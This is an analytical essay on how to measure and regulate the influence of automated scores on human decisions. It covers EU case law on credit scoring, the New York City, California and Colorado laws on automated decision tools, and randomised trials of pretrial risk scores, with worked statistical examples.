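Suppose a credit agency sells the same score to two banks, and each bank receives 200 applications from people with low scores. Bank A's applicants already have current accounts there, so the bank knows who is often overdrawn. Its software refuses anyone whose score is below a threshold, and staff make very few exceptions. Bank B has not dealt with its applicants before, and its loan officers consider the score alongside payslips. Each bank then runs a withholding test to find out how many of these people it would refuse without the score.

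| Of 200 applicants with low scores | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused with the score | 196 (98%) | 120 (60%) |
| Refused without the score | 186 (93%) | 40 (20%) |
| Extra refusals due to the score | 10 | 80 |

The kind of evidence that the CJEU accepted would show that Bank A draws strongly on the score, but probably not that Bank B does, since 60% is not "almost all cases". Yet the score causes eight times as many refusals at Bank B as at Bank A, because Bank A would have refused nearly the same people based on its own records.

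The CJEU still has good reason to ask whether a bank "draws strongly" on a score, which concerns how the bank decides rather than the score's influence, meaning how much difference it makes. If Bank A refuses someone because she falls below the threshold, the score is the actual ground of refusal, and she needs to know how the agency arrived at it even if the bank could have found another ground. But a refusal rate is a poor guide to influence, and anyone who used it to check whether the score was a minor input would pick the wrong bank.

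Two-thirds of Bank B's refusals in this group (80 of 120) would not have happened without the score. A judge who saw only the 60% might conclude that the loan officers were exercising their own judgement. After seeing the test result, the judge might conclude that Bank B, too, drew strongly on the score.

The example is also a problem for the agency. If the test is applied to each bank separately, someone who applies to both on the same day could have Article 22 rights over the score sent to Bank A but not over the identical score sent to Bank B. If it is applied to all customers together, the agency's low scores lead to refusal in 316 of 400 cases, or 79%, and it is unclear whether that is strong enough.

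### How strong, and who has to prove it

The CJEU did not define "strongly", a word it repeated from the Wiesbaden court's question. Elsewhere in the judgment, it says the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, which sounds more demanding. If a score accounts for half of a lender's points system, the lender might draw on it strongly without the score determining most outcomes. Mondaq likewise asks what features would show strong reliance in practice. Some US laws also depend on how much a tool influences a decision, and their drafters have tried harder to define the threshold.

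The CJEU also did not say who has to prove reliance. It noted that under Article 5(2) of the GDPR the *controller*, the organisation that determines why and how personal data are processed, must be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's principles, including lawfulness. A claimant could reasonably argue from this that an agency must show that its customers do not rely heavily on its scores. The agency could also reasonably reply that Article 22 applies to its scores only if customers rely heavily on them, so the person who invokes the article should prove that first.

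In practice, none of the parties is well placed to produce the evidence. The applicant sees only one refusal. The agency knows the score but not necessarily the outcome. If it also records new loans, it could work out which requests led to a loan, but not why the others failed. The bank knows its refusal rates, but it cannot tell what it would have decided without the score unless it withholds the score in some cases or has staff decide old files again without it.

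An agency could write into its contracts that customers must treat the score as one factor among several. Such a clause would be weak evidence, because the test concerns what customers do. The agency could instead require customers to report refusals by score band, which would quantify the Wiesbaden finding. But it might then discover that Article 22 applies to it, so it has little reason to ask for these reports. A data protection authority could gather the same figures from several banks without that conflict of interest.

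### What the agency has to explain

When Article 22 applies, the person is entitled to an explanation, and the CJEU considered what that involves in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. An Austrian court had issued a final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, and the court enforcing that ruling asked the CJEU what the company had to do to comply.

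According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment of 27 February 2025, the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Schufa's original reply to OQ, which only cited trade secrecy, would no longer be enough.

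Telling someone how different data would have changed the result is a small test of influence, but it covers only the agency's part of the pipeline. Suppose an agency tells a customer that without one late bill her score would have been 62 instead of 55. She lost the phone contract because of that bill if the operator requires 60, but the bill made no difference if it requires 70. The agency may not know the operator's threshold, and the operator may not know how the bill affected the score, so she needs information from both to learn why she was refused.

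The right to this explanation depends on Article 22, which covers a score only if its recipient relies on it strongly. A person may therefore have to show how a bank uses her score before the agency has to tell her how it calculated the score.

### Proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when such decisions are allowed. It would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. AK Europa (2026) criticised the plan as a move away from a general ban on automated decisions.

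The member states have resisted the first of these changes. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the Commission's restructuring of the article. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April explanatory note, describes a later version that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions but accepts the Commission's point about contracts. A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) adds that the organisation should use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

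The change to the contract exception would help lenders most. A bank could argue that an automated refusal was necessary for a loan contract even though it employs loan officers who could have decided. It is less clear that a credit agency could use this argument, because it has no contract with the applicant. However, Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", and the bank is one.

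The May draft does not define "decision" or specify how much reliance is enough, so it would leave the CJEU's "draws strongly" test unchanged. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position, and Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects that in February.

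## New York City, California and Colorado: laws that depend on how much a tool influences decisions

The CJEU did not say how strongly a bank must draw on a score, or who has to prove it. Three American jurisdictions have tried to write such a threshold into law. New York City has enforced its law on hiring tools since July 2023. California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making and Colorado's new statute both apply from 1 January 2027. Both cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and Colorado's also covers insurance and public benefits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

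### Weight, human involvement and effect

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to tools that produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, and must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

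The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed the broad phrase "substantially assist" in its implementing rule. A tool counts only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

An employer can state a score's weight precisely, but the weight doesn't measure how much the score influences the result. Suppose an employer ranks candidates by a weighted total of three marks out of 100, with 35% for an interview, 35% for a work sample and 30% for a software score. The software score has the lowest weight, so the tool falls outside the rule. But if the human markers give most candidates similar marks, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the software's scores have a standard deviation of 20, the software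 contributes (0.3 × 20)² = 36 to the variance of the total, while each human mark contributes (0.35 × 5)², or about 3. If the three marks are uncorrelated, the software accounts for about 85% of the variation between candidates and largely determines who comes first.

An employer can also avoid the rule by regrouping its criteria. If a tool's score counts for 40% of a candidate's total, and an interview and a work sample count for 30% each, the score is the heaviest criterion. If the employer merges the interview and work sample into one "human assessment" worth 60%, the score is no longer the heaviest, although every candidate's total stays the same.

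As Zweifel-Keegan summarises them, California's regulations instead cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision with no human involved. To count as involved, a person must understand the output well enough to use it, analyse it together with the other relevant facts, and have the authority to decide differently based on that analysis.

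This test sets requirements for the reviewer but no limit on how much the tool may influence her. A trained recruiter who carefully considers every score and agrees with all of them counts as involved, so the tool is outside the regulations. The test is still stricter than DHS's apparent practice of counting any human review, because the reviewer has to analyse the output. An inspector could check her knowledge from training records and her authority from a job description. To check whether she analyses the output, the inspector would have to watch her work or plant wrong scores and see whether she catches them.

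Colorado's threshold is the only one of the three that refers directly to an effect on the outcome. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, automated decision-making technology (ADMT) *materially influences* a decision if its output meets two conditions. The output must be "a non-de minimis factor that is used in making a consequential decision", meaning one that is not too small to matter. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". The definition excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses".

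The word "constraining" should cover a filter that removes applicants before anyone sees them. The last phrase is harder to interpret. The law firm ZwillGen takes the definition to require that a system actually affect the outcome, which would make influence a factual question that someone could test. But a ranking that changes the order in which a recruiter reads CVs alters *how* she decides even if she hires the same person, and a regulator could argue that this is enough.

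CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected that Colorado's threshold is significantly lower than California's. It is also lower than New York's. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, include a sample disclosure for an employer that gives a software score the same weight as its interviewers' scores, so the department evidently regarded that tool as covered. New York's rule on weights would not cover the same tool, because the software score does not count for more than the others.

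### What Colorado replaced

Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205 of 2024, never took effect. It regulated systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, which, according to Mondaq, required only that the system assist in the decision and be capable of altering it. That threshold was low, but the law excluded systems intended to perform a narrow procedural task. It also excluded systems intended to detect patterns in decisions, or departures from those patterns, if they were not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. Both exclusions closely resemble conditions in the EU exemption.

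On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the law that replaced the Colorado AI Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law raises the threshold for influence and weakens the exclusions. It no longer excludes pattern detection, and it excludes narrow procedural tasks only if they produce no predictions or inferences about people and do not "materially influence a consequential decision". A tool without material influence is outside the law anyway, so this exclusion seems to exempt nothing further. A company that wants to stay out of scope has to show that its tool has no material influence, and it gains little by showing that the task is narrow.

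One exclusion still depends on the task alone. The statute does not count a tool as ADMT if an individual uses it "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A separate exclusion for summarising and organising applies only if the system produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision, but this one has no such condition. Read literally, it would exempt a program that condenses each CV to three sentences, even if the recruiter reads nothing else. It would probably also exempt the document sorter and its 60 refusals. The main limit is the word "solely", which excludes a summariser that also ranks candidates from the exemption.

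Under the statute, a company that makes a component intended for use in a covered system also counts as a developer, unless someone else builds the component into such a system without the company's "actual knowledge". The Colorado Department of Law's August draft would also require "midstream developers", firms that build other companies' covered technology into their own products, to make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developers' documentation and pass it on to their customers. This would help an employer trace a pipeline with several suppliers. But the knowledge requirement gives component makers a reason not to ask what their customers are building, because they are less likely to acquire any duties if they don't know.

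### Who has to prove influence

The statute lets Colorado's attorney general clarify "materially influence" through presumptions, examples and objective indicators. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office collected informal comments until 13 July 2026 and filed draft rules on 11 August. A revised draft followed on 6 October and a hearing on 26 October.

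The October draft presumed that an output had materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as the software, so it would apply more often to more accurate tools.

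The objection is correct about the evidence. Suppose a recruiter picks 20 people to interview, and 18 of them are among the software's top 20. If she would have picked 16 of those 18 without the software, the score changed only two of those choices, but all 18 match its ranking. Only a withholding test, or something close to it, could distinguish those two choices from the other 16.

The presumption is easier to defend as a rule about who has to prove what. The employer has the records and controls the process, while the rejected applicant usually has only a short email. A mistaken presumption also places a fairly modest burden on the employer, who must give notices, explanations and a chance of human review, but it does not establish that anyone discriminated.

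Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, though they were not yet final in early December. Under the adopted text Staney quotes, the presumption applies if the technology produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. Whether the decision was consistent with the output now seems to matter to the employer's rebuttal instead, because the employer can use an inconsistent decision as evidence against influence.

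An employer can also rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial other information, had the time and authority to conduct her own review, and knew the subject. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer cannot rebut it if she simply hires the first name on a ranked list.

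All of this is evidence about process, and it can mislead in either direction. The manager may have had plenty of time and expertise but still interpreted every work sample in light of a score she saw first, and a record of her review would not reveal this anchoring. A hurried manager with no notes may have ignored the score completely. A withholding test would give more direct evidence, but none of the items Staney quotes from the list describes one.

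Crenshaw adds that the October draft accepted a consistently applied hard cut-off as grounds for rebuttal. This makes sense if the cut-off does not depend on the tool. A hospital that rejects every applicant without a nursing licence would reject the same people whatever their scores. But if the cut-off is a minimum AI score, applying it consistently counts against rebuttal, because the software then determines the result every time.

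SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, wanted the rules to recognise that "automated out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. If a lender's software approves routine applications and passes the rest to staff, the software refuses nobody. But the applicants it passes on face scrutiny that the others don't, and some may be refused loans that the software would have approved if it had sorted them differently. Consumer groups pressed for stronger rules, as did EPIC, a privacy organisation, in its testimony at the October hearing.

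Human review of rejected applications may provide some evidence of a tool's influence. An applicant who receives an adverse decision can ask for this review to the extent that it is commercially reasonable, and the adopted rules bar AI from assisting in it. If reviewers overturned 30% of the rejections they examined, that would suggest the original process depended heavily on the tool or was careless in some other way. The overturn rate would still be a poor substitute for a withholding test, because the people who ask for review are not a random sample and some will have corrected their data first. Under the statute, the reviewer should also understand the original output, so she may well see the tool's score.

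In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act, and the US Department of Justice intervened to support the challenge (Holland & Knight, 2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was suspended. Staney reports that a court order keeps it on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. The new statute can therefore take effect on 1 January 2027 while enforcement is still on hold.

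### One ranking tool under three definitions

Suppose a company large enough for California's privacy law to apply hires in all three places. It receives 400 applications for a job, wants to interview 20 people, and uses software that scores each CV from 0 to 100 and ranks the applicants. The table shows how the three definitions would probably apply to four ways of using the software.

| How the company uses the ranking | New York City | California | Colorado |
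|---|---|---|---|
| The software rejects everyone outside the top 20 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter reads the top 50 CVs and picks 20 | Probably covered, since only the score counted for the other 350 | Probably covered for the other 350 | Covered |
| A recruiter reads all 400 CVs and gives the score less weight than experience or qualifications | Not covered | Not covered if she passes the three-part test | Presumed covered, but the company can rebut this |
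| A recruiter picks 20 from the CVs, then looks at the scores and replaces three people who scored badly | Covered, since the score overruled her | Not covered if she passes the three-part test | Covered |

The last row shows influence most clearly, because the recruiter committed to her choices before she saw the scores, so the three changes can be counted. California's law would still not cover this use, because a competent person with authority made each change. In the third row, the company's procedures don't show whether the score changed no choices or a dozen. New York City classifies that use by the score's declared weight, California by the recruiter's competence and conduct, and Colorado by what the company can document.

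The first row shows a small gap in Colorado's presumption. As Staney quotes it, the presumption applies when the employer reviews the output, and nobody does that if the software rejects people automatically. The statutory definition still covers the tool, since it plainly constrains the decision, but the attorney general might have to prove this without the presumption.

The software vendor cannot know which row its customer is in. Under the EU AI Act, it would not need to know, because scoring applicants is profiling, which rules out the exemption in all four cases.

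### Missing audits in New York

New York City has the longest record of what happens when employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough to be covered by the law. An employer that concludes its tool is not covered does not have to tell anyone.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) sent 155 student investigators to look for the required documents as a job applicant would. The investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

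These figures are compatible with almost any level of compliance, even though they suggest widespread violations. An employer with no published audit might not use such software at all. It might use the software but give the score less weight than another factor, in which case the law does not apply. It might be breaking the law, or it might have posted the audit where the students did not find it. Wright and colleagues call this result "null compliance" because the absence of an audit does not show that an employer has failed to comply.

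The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which is unknown. If 39 did (10%), then 18 published audits would mean that 46% of them complied with the requirement to publish one. If 235 did (60%), fewer than 8% complied. A survey of websites cannot distinguish these cases, because whether a tool is covered depends on how each employer combines its score with other criteria, and that information is in internal documents or known only to recruiters.

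For the same reason, an employer that publishes no audit has not validly claimed to be out of scope. Such a claim would have to state which tool the employer uses, what else it considers and how much each part counts, so that someone could check it. The employer may never have considered whether the law covers its tool.

The audits that employers did publish are also hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported *impact ratios* above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American discrimination cases. The tools may really produce such similar rates across groups. But an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that its recruiters do not rely much on the score, and Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain why so few published ratios are low.

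The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of DCWP's enforcement found that the department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, 75% never reached DCWP. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

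The gap between one and 17 suggests that DCWP did not look very hard. The 17 cases were not necessarily breaches, because confirming a breach would require knowing how the company used its tool, which a public website rarely reveals. The small number of complaints is also uninformative, since applicants who receive no notice have no particular reason to suspect that software scored them.

One remedy would be to make employers record and publish their reasons for deciding that a tool is out of scope. The EU comes closer to this than New York, because a provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption has to register, although the public entry no longer includes its reasons. Registration at least lets a regulator count the claims and choose some to investigate.

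Colorado requires no such declaration, and only companies that use covered technology must keep records, for three years. A company that wrongly believes it is out of scope may therefore have no records, which will make the presumption hard to rebut if someone investigates. Rejected applicants cannot sue under the act, so investigating falls to the attorney general, whose department received $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time post for the act's first budget year.

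## Pretrial risk scores: what randomly withholding a score shows

A withholding test uses the decisions themselves as evidence, rather than the records of how a decider worked that Colorado's rules cover. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a test for 30 months on a score that judges see when deciding whether an arrested person must pay to leave jail. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* as, to their knowledge, the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in the criminal justice system.

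### What the score tells a judge

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides the terms on which the person may go home until the case ends. In Dane County, the judge chooses mainly between a *signature bond*, a signed promise to return to court, and *cash bail*, a deposit the person must pay before going home. A *pretrial risk score* estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released.

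The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers developed with money from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It rates the risk of failing to appear and the risk of new criminal activity, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. A second step, the decision-making framework, combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The judge can ignore the recommendation.

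### The Dane County trial

A clerk numbered each case as it arrived. If the last digit was even, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them; otherwise, the judge got no printout. Only the clerk knew which numbers were coming next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group or the other.

Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 people's first arrests from the first 12 months. The judge gave signature bonds in 705 of 948 cases (74.4%) with the printout and 705 of 943 (74.8%) without it. From that comparison alone, the score seems to have hardly mattered.

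In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) split the same cases by what the tool recommended. The tool produced a recommendation for every case, including those where the judge did not see it.

| The tool recommended | Signature bonds without the printout | Signature bonds with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) |
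| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (56.7%) | 162 of 335 (48.4%) |
| All cases | 705 of 943 (74.8%) | 705 of 948 (74.4%) |

The printout made the judge more lenient where the tool recommended leniency and harsher where it recommended bail, and the two shifts almost cancelled out, leaving an average effect close to zero. The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it, a rise of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. The recommendation in a case is the same whether or not the judge sees it, so agreement can only change if the decision changes. The printout therefore changed the decision in at least about 5.6% of cases, give or take sampling error.

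The final results show an effect in the same direction. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Most of the difference was due to bail of $500 or less being more common when the printout was available.

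The same summary concludes that the tool "simply had no effect", meaning no effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness. Danser and colleagues' best guess is that the tool sorted people poorly by risk and that bail deterred very few of them. Only about 5% of arrested people seemed to be people who would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant gain in the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The score still had a material influence, because a person with a score of 5 who had to find $500 was affected even if the money didn't change how she behaved afterwards. A supplier who cited these findings to claim otherwise would be wrong.

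An average can also hide a change in how consistent judges' decisions are. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports an interim analysis of 2,262 arrests. When judges had the printout, their decisions shifted only mildly towards the recommendations, but bail types and amounts varied much less.

The trial is an imperfect measure of the score's effect. The printout also listed the person's criminal history, so some of its effect may come from having those facts at hand rather than from the numbers. The prosecution and defence had the printout too, so the trial also measured the effect of whatever they argued from it. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, the early data come from only one judge, who may not resemble other judges.

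### The same kind of tool in other courts

A newer trial of the PSA in four Utah counties had a different result. The trial randomised by defendant, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without requiring cash bail when they had no PSA and 23.6% when they had one, a rise of 5.3 points with a standard error of about 0.8.

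One reason for the contrast is that disagreements in Utah were almost all in the same direction. Without the PSA, judges set bail against its recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases, and released someone against its advice in only 5.0%. Moving towards the tool's advice therefore nearly always meant moving towards release, with few changes towards bail to offset this. Working conditions may also matter, since Utah judges decided from a file on a screen, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers, so the PSA made up a larger part of what they knew.

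A risk score's influence on judges can change over time, as it did in Kentucky. After the state made risk assessment mandatory, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to research by the law professor Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) describes. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared as judges returned to their earlier habits. A withholding test in the first few months would probably have found a much larger influence than a test of the same software five years later. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, whereas following the tool's advice would have raised it by 37 points, and that judges varied widely in how they responded.

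These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in Kentucky's courts at the time could explain part of the difference. The economist Albright found a cleaner comparison in the same state. In June 2011, the recommendations to judges changed but the risk predictions did not. Kentucky had used algorithms to assess defendants since 1976, as the Minneapolis Fed notes in its account of the study, so judges were already familiar with scores.

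Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 50%. Albright's explanation is that if a released person commits a crime, the mistake harms the judge less when the official advice was to release. The prediction was no more sophisticated after June 2011 than before, but adding a recommendation changed how much it influenced decisions. Judges also departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score, so the tool's influence depended on the defendant's race.

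Judges in Virginia see a risk score when they sentence people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response but systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing reoffending. The state saw no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. An earlier version of the paper reports that sentences became longer for people with higher scores and shorter for people with lower scores, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over the years.

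### A number from a pair of dice

*Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether a number has to be informative, as a risk score might be, to influence a legal decision. German legal professionals read about an invented shoplifting case and rolled a pair of dice that the researchers had loaded to total either 3 or 9. They treated the total as a prosecutor's demand in months, considered whether it was too high or too low, and then chose a sentence. Those who rolled 9 gave an average sentence of 7.8 months, 2.5 months longer than the 5.3-month average among those who rolled 3.

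This is a very pure form of anchoring, since the participants had produced the number themselves and had every reason to think it was random. The experiment was small, and no real defendant was sentenced. The instructions also made people think about the number before they answered, which a busy judge with a printout may not do. Bystranowski and colleagues (2021) pooled many experiments on anchoring in legal decisions and found an effect overall. That supports the general idea, but repeating the dice procedure with new judges would give better evidence for this result.

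If the finding holds in real courts, an inaccurate score can still do harm, and a supplier could not argue that a score containing little information must have little influence. Real scores that a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania accidentally got wrong provide a more direct test.

### How many cases it takes to show that influence is small

A supplier who wants an exemption has to show that its component has almost no effect, whereas most experiments are designed to show that an effect exists. A result that is "not statistically significant" is therefore not enough. Suppose an agency normally grants 70% of applications and tests a score on 200 of them, showing it in 100 cases and hiding it in the rest. If the score changes the grant rate by 5 points, the test has only about a 12% chance of detecting the change, so the supplier could report "no significant effect" about 88% of the time.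 A smaller test would make that result even more likely.

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof, so the supplier has to show that the effect is negligible. The tester first chooses a margin, δ, below which an effect counts as negligible. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out effects as large as +δ and −δ. If each is run at the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the average effect lies entirely between −δ and +δ. If the data are sparse, the interval is too wide to fit within the margin and the supplier fails.

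When the true effect is zero, the number of cases needed in each arm of the experiment is approximately

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / δ²

Here *p* is the usual grant rate. The value *z*₁ is 1.645, from the 5% level of each one-sided test. The value *z*₂ is also 1.645, because 90% power (a 90% chance that a harmless component passes) leaves a 10% risk of failure, split between the two sides. With *p* = 0.7, the numerator is 0.42 × 10.82, or about 4.55.

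| Margin (δ) | Cases per arm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,800 | about 3,600 |
| 1 point | about 45,000 | about 91,000 |

The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a margin one-fifth as wide needs 25 times as many cases. Even a small true effect increases the number further. If the component changes the grant rate by half a percentage point, showing that the effect is below one point takes about 144,000 cases per arm.

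In Dane County the difference was −0.4 points with a standard error of 2.0, for a 90% interval from −3.7 to +2.9. The early data therefore support the claim that the average effect was smaller than 4 points, but not that it was smaller than 3. The county had 1,891 usable first arrests in a year. At that rate, it would need about two years to test a 5-point margin and 48 years to test a 1-point margin, which is presumably longer than it would keep the same software.

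Someone has to choose the margin, because statistics can't determine it and neither Colorado's phrase "non-de minimis" nor the EU's "materially influence" contains a number. A regulator who accepts a margin of 5 percentage points accepts that a component may change the outcome for a net 500 people in every 10,000. The tester also has to fix the margin before seeing the data, since otherwise a supplier can choose one wide enough to contain its interval.

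### How many decisions could have flipped

Suppose a very large trial finds that the agency grants exactly 70% of applications with the score and exactly 70% without it, so the average effect is certainly zero. To see what this implies for individual cases, suppose we also knew how each application would turn out with the score and without it.

| | Granted with the score | Refused with the score |
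|---|---|---|
| Granted without the score | *a* | *c* |
| Refused without the score | *b* | *d* |

The letters are shares of all cases and add up to 1. The grant rate is *p* = *a* + *c* without the score and *q* = *a* + *b* with it. The trial measures *p* and *q*, and therefore the average effect, *q* − *p* = *b* − *c*. The flip rate is *b* + *c*. A trial of this kind can't measure it, because each applicant appears in only one arm.

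Adding the two grant rates gives *p* + *q* = 2*a* + *b* + *c*, so the flip rate equals *p* + *q* − 2*a*. The only unknown is *a*, the share granted either way. It cannot be larger than the smaller of *p* and *q*, nor can it be smaller than *p* + *q* − 1, since two groups that each contain 70% of the applicants must overlap by at least 40%. Putting in those extremes gives

|*p* − *q*| ≤ flip rate ≤ min(*p* + *q*, 2 − *p* − *q*)

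With both rates at 70%, *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.7, and the flip rate between 0 and 60%. In the worst case, using the score changes the decision for 600 out of 1,000 applicants. The agency accepts all 300 it would otherwise have refused and refuses 300 it would otherwise have accepted, so the total accepted is still 700.

For Dane County, the two overall rates are consistent with any flip rate from 0.4% to about 51%. A real score is unlikely to reach the top of that range, but the bounds show that a supplier can justifiably claim very little from an average alone.

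### When the habit carries over

A withholding test assumes that the cases without the score show how the judge would decide if the tool did not exist. But the same judge handles both kinds of case. She may learn from the printouts that the tool gives heavy weight to past failures to appear, and start doing the same in cases without a printout. The two groups would then look alike because the tool had influenced both. Dane County began providing the PSA about a month before the trial started, so the judge could have picked up such habits by then.

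Conversely, a judge who gets the score in only half her cases may decide that the fairest policy is to treat everyone alike and ignore it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* models this by letting her responsiveness, the chance that she follows the tool when it disagrees with her, rise with the share of cases in which she sees the score. Suppose her responsiveness is *b* + *ax*, where *x* is that share, and following the tool in every case would change the rate of a decision by ρ. A test that shows the score in half of the cases measures a change of ρ(*b* + *a*/2), but full use would produce a change of ρ(*b* + *a*), so the test understates the effect by *a*ρ/2.

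In a hypothetical county where ρ is 20 points, *b* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.4, the trial finds an effect of 6 points, and the effect rises to 10 points once the county adopts the tool for everyone. But if judges grow tired of high-risk warnings, a trial that shows them half as many will overstate the effect of full adoption.

Imai and colleagues tested for spillover by checking whether the judge's decisions depended on how many printouts she had received on the previous hearing day. They found no sign of it (*p* = 0.71), but they advise caution because the test was likely to detect only a large effect. It had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect if going from no printouts to all printouts on the previous day multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by 2.7. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* points out a more fundamental problem. The test varies which cases had printouts but leaves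 the overall share at about half, so it cannot detect a habit that depends on that share.

The same paper reports simulations that reassigned the Dane County cases to simulated judges. Changing which judges saw which scores could alter the estimated effect as much as tenfold for non-white women, with little change for white men. Because the simulated judges' responses follow from the model's assumptions, the tenfold figure shows how large the error in a trial could be but does not estimate the error in this one.

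### What it costs to narrow the gaps

Withholding tests can show more than an average effect if researchers also split the cases into groups. In the Dane County data, splitting the cases by recommendation raised the lowest possible flip rate from 0.4% to more than 5%. The highest possible rate stayed at about 51% because the judge still decided both ways in each group. To lower it, researchers have to find groups in which nearly everyone gets the same answer. For example, suppose an agency grants 98% of one half of its applications and 42% of the other half, with or without the score. Analyzing the halves separately lowers the highest possible flip rate from 60% to 44%.

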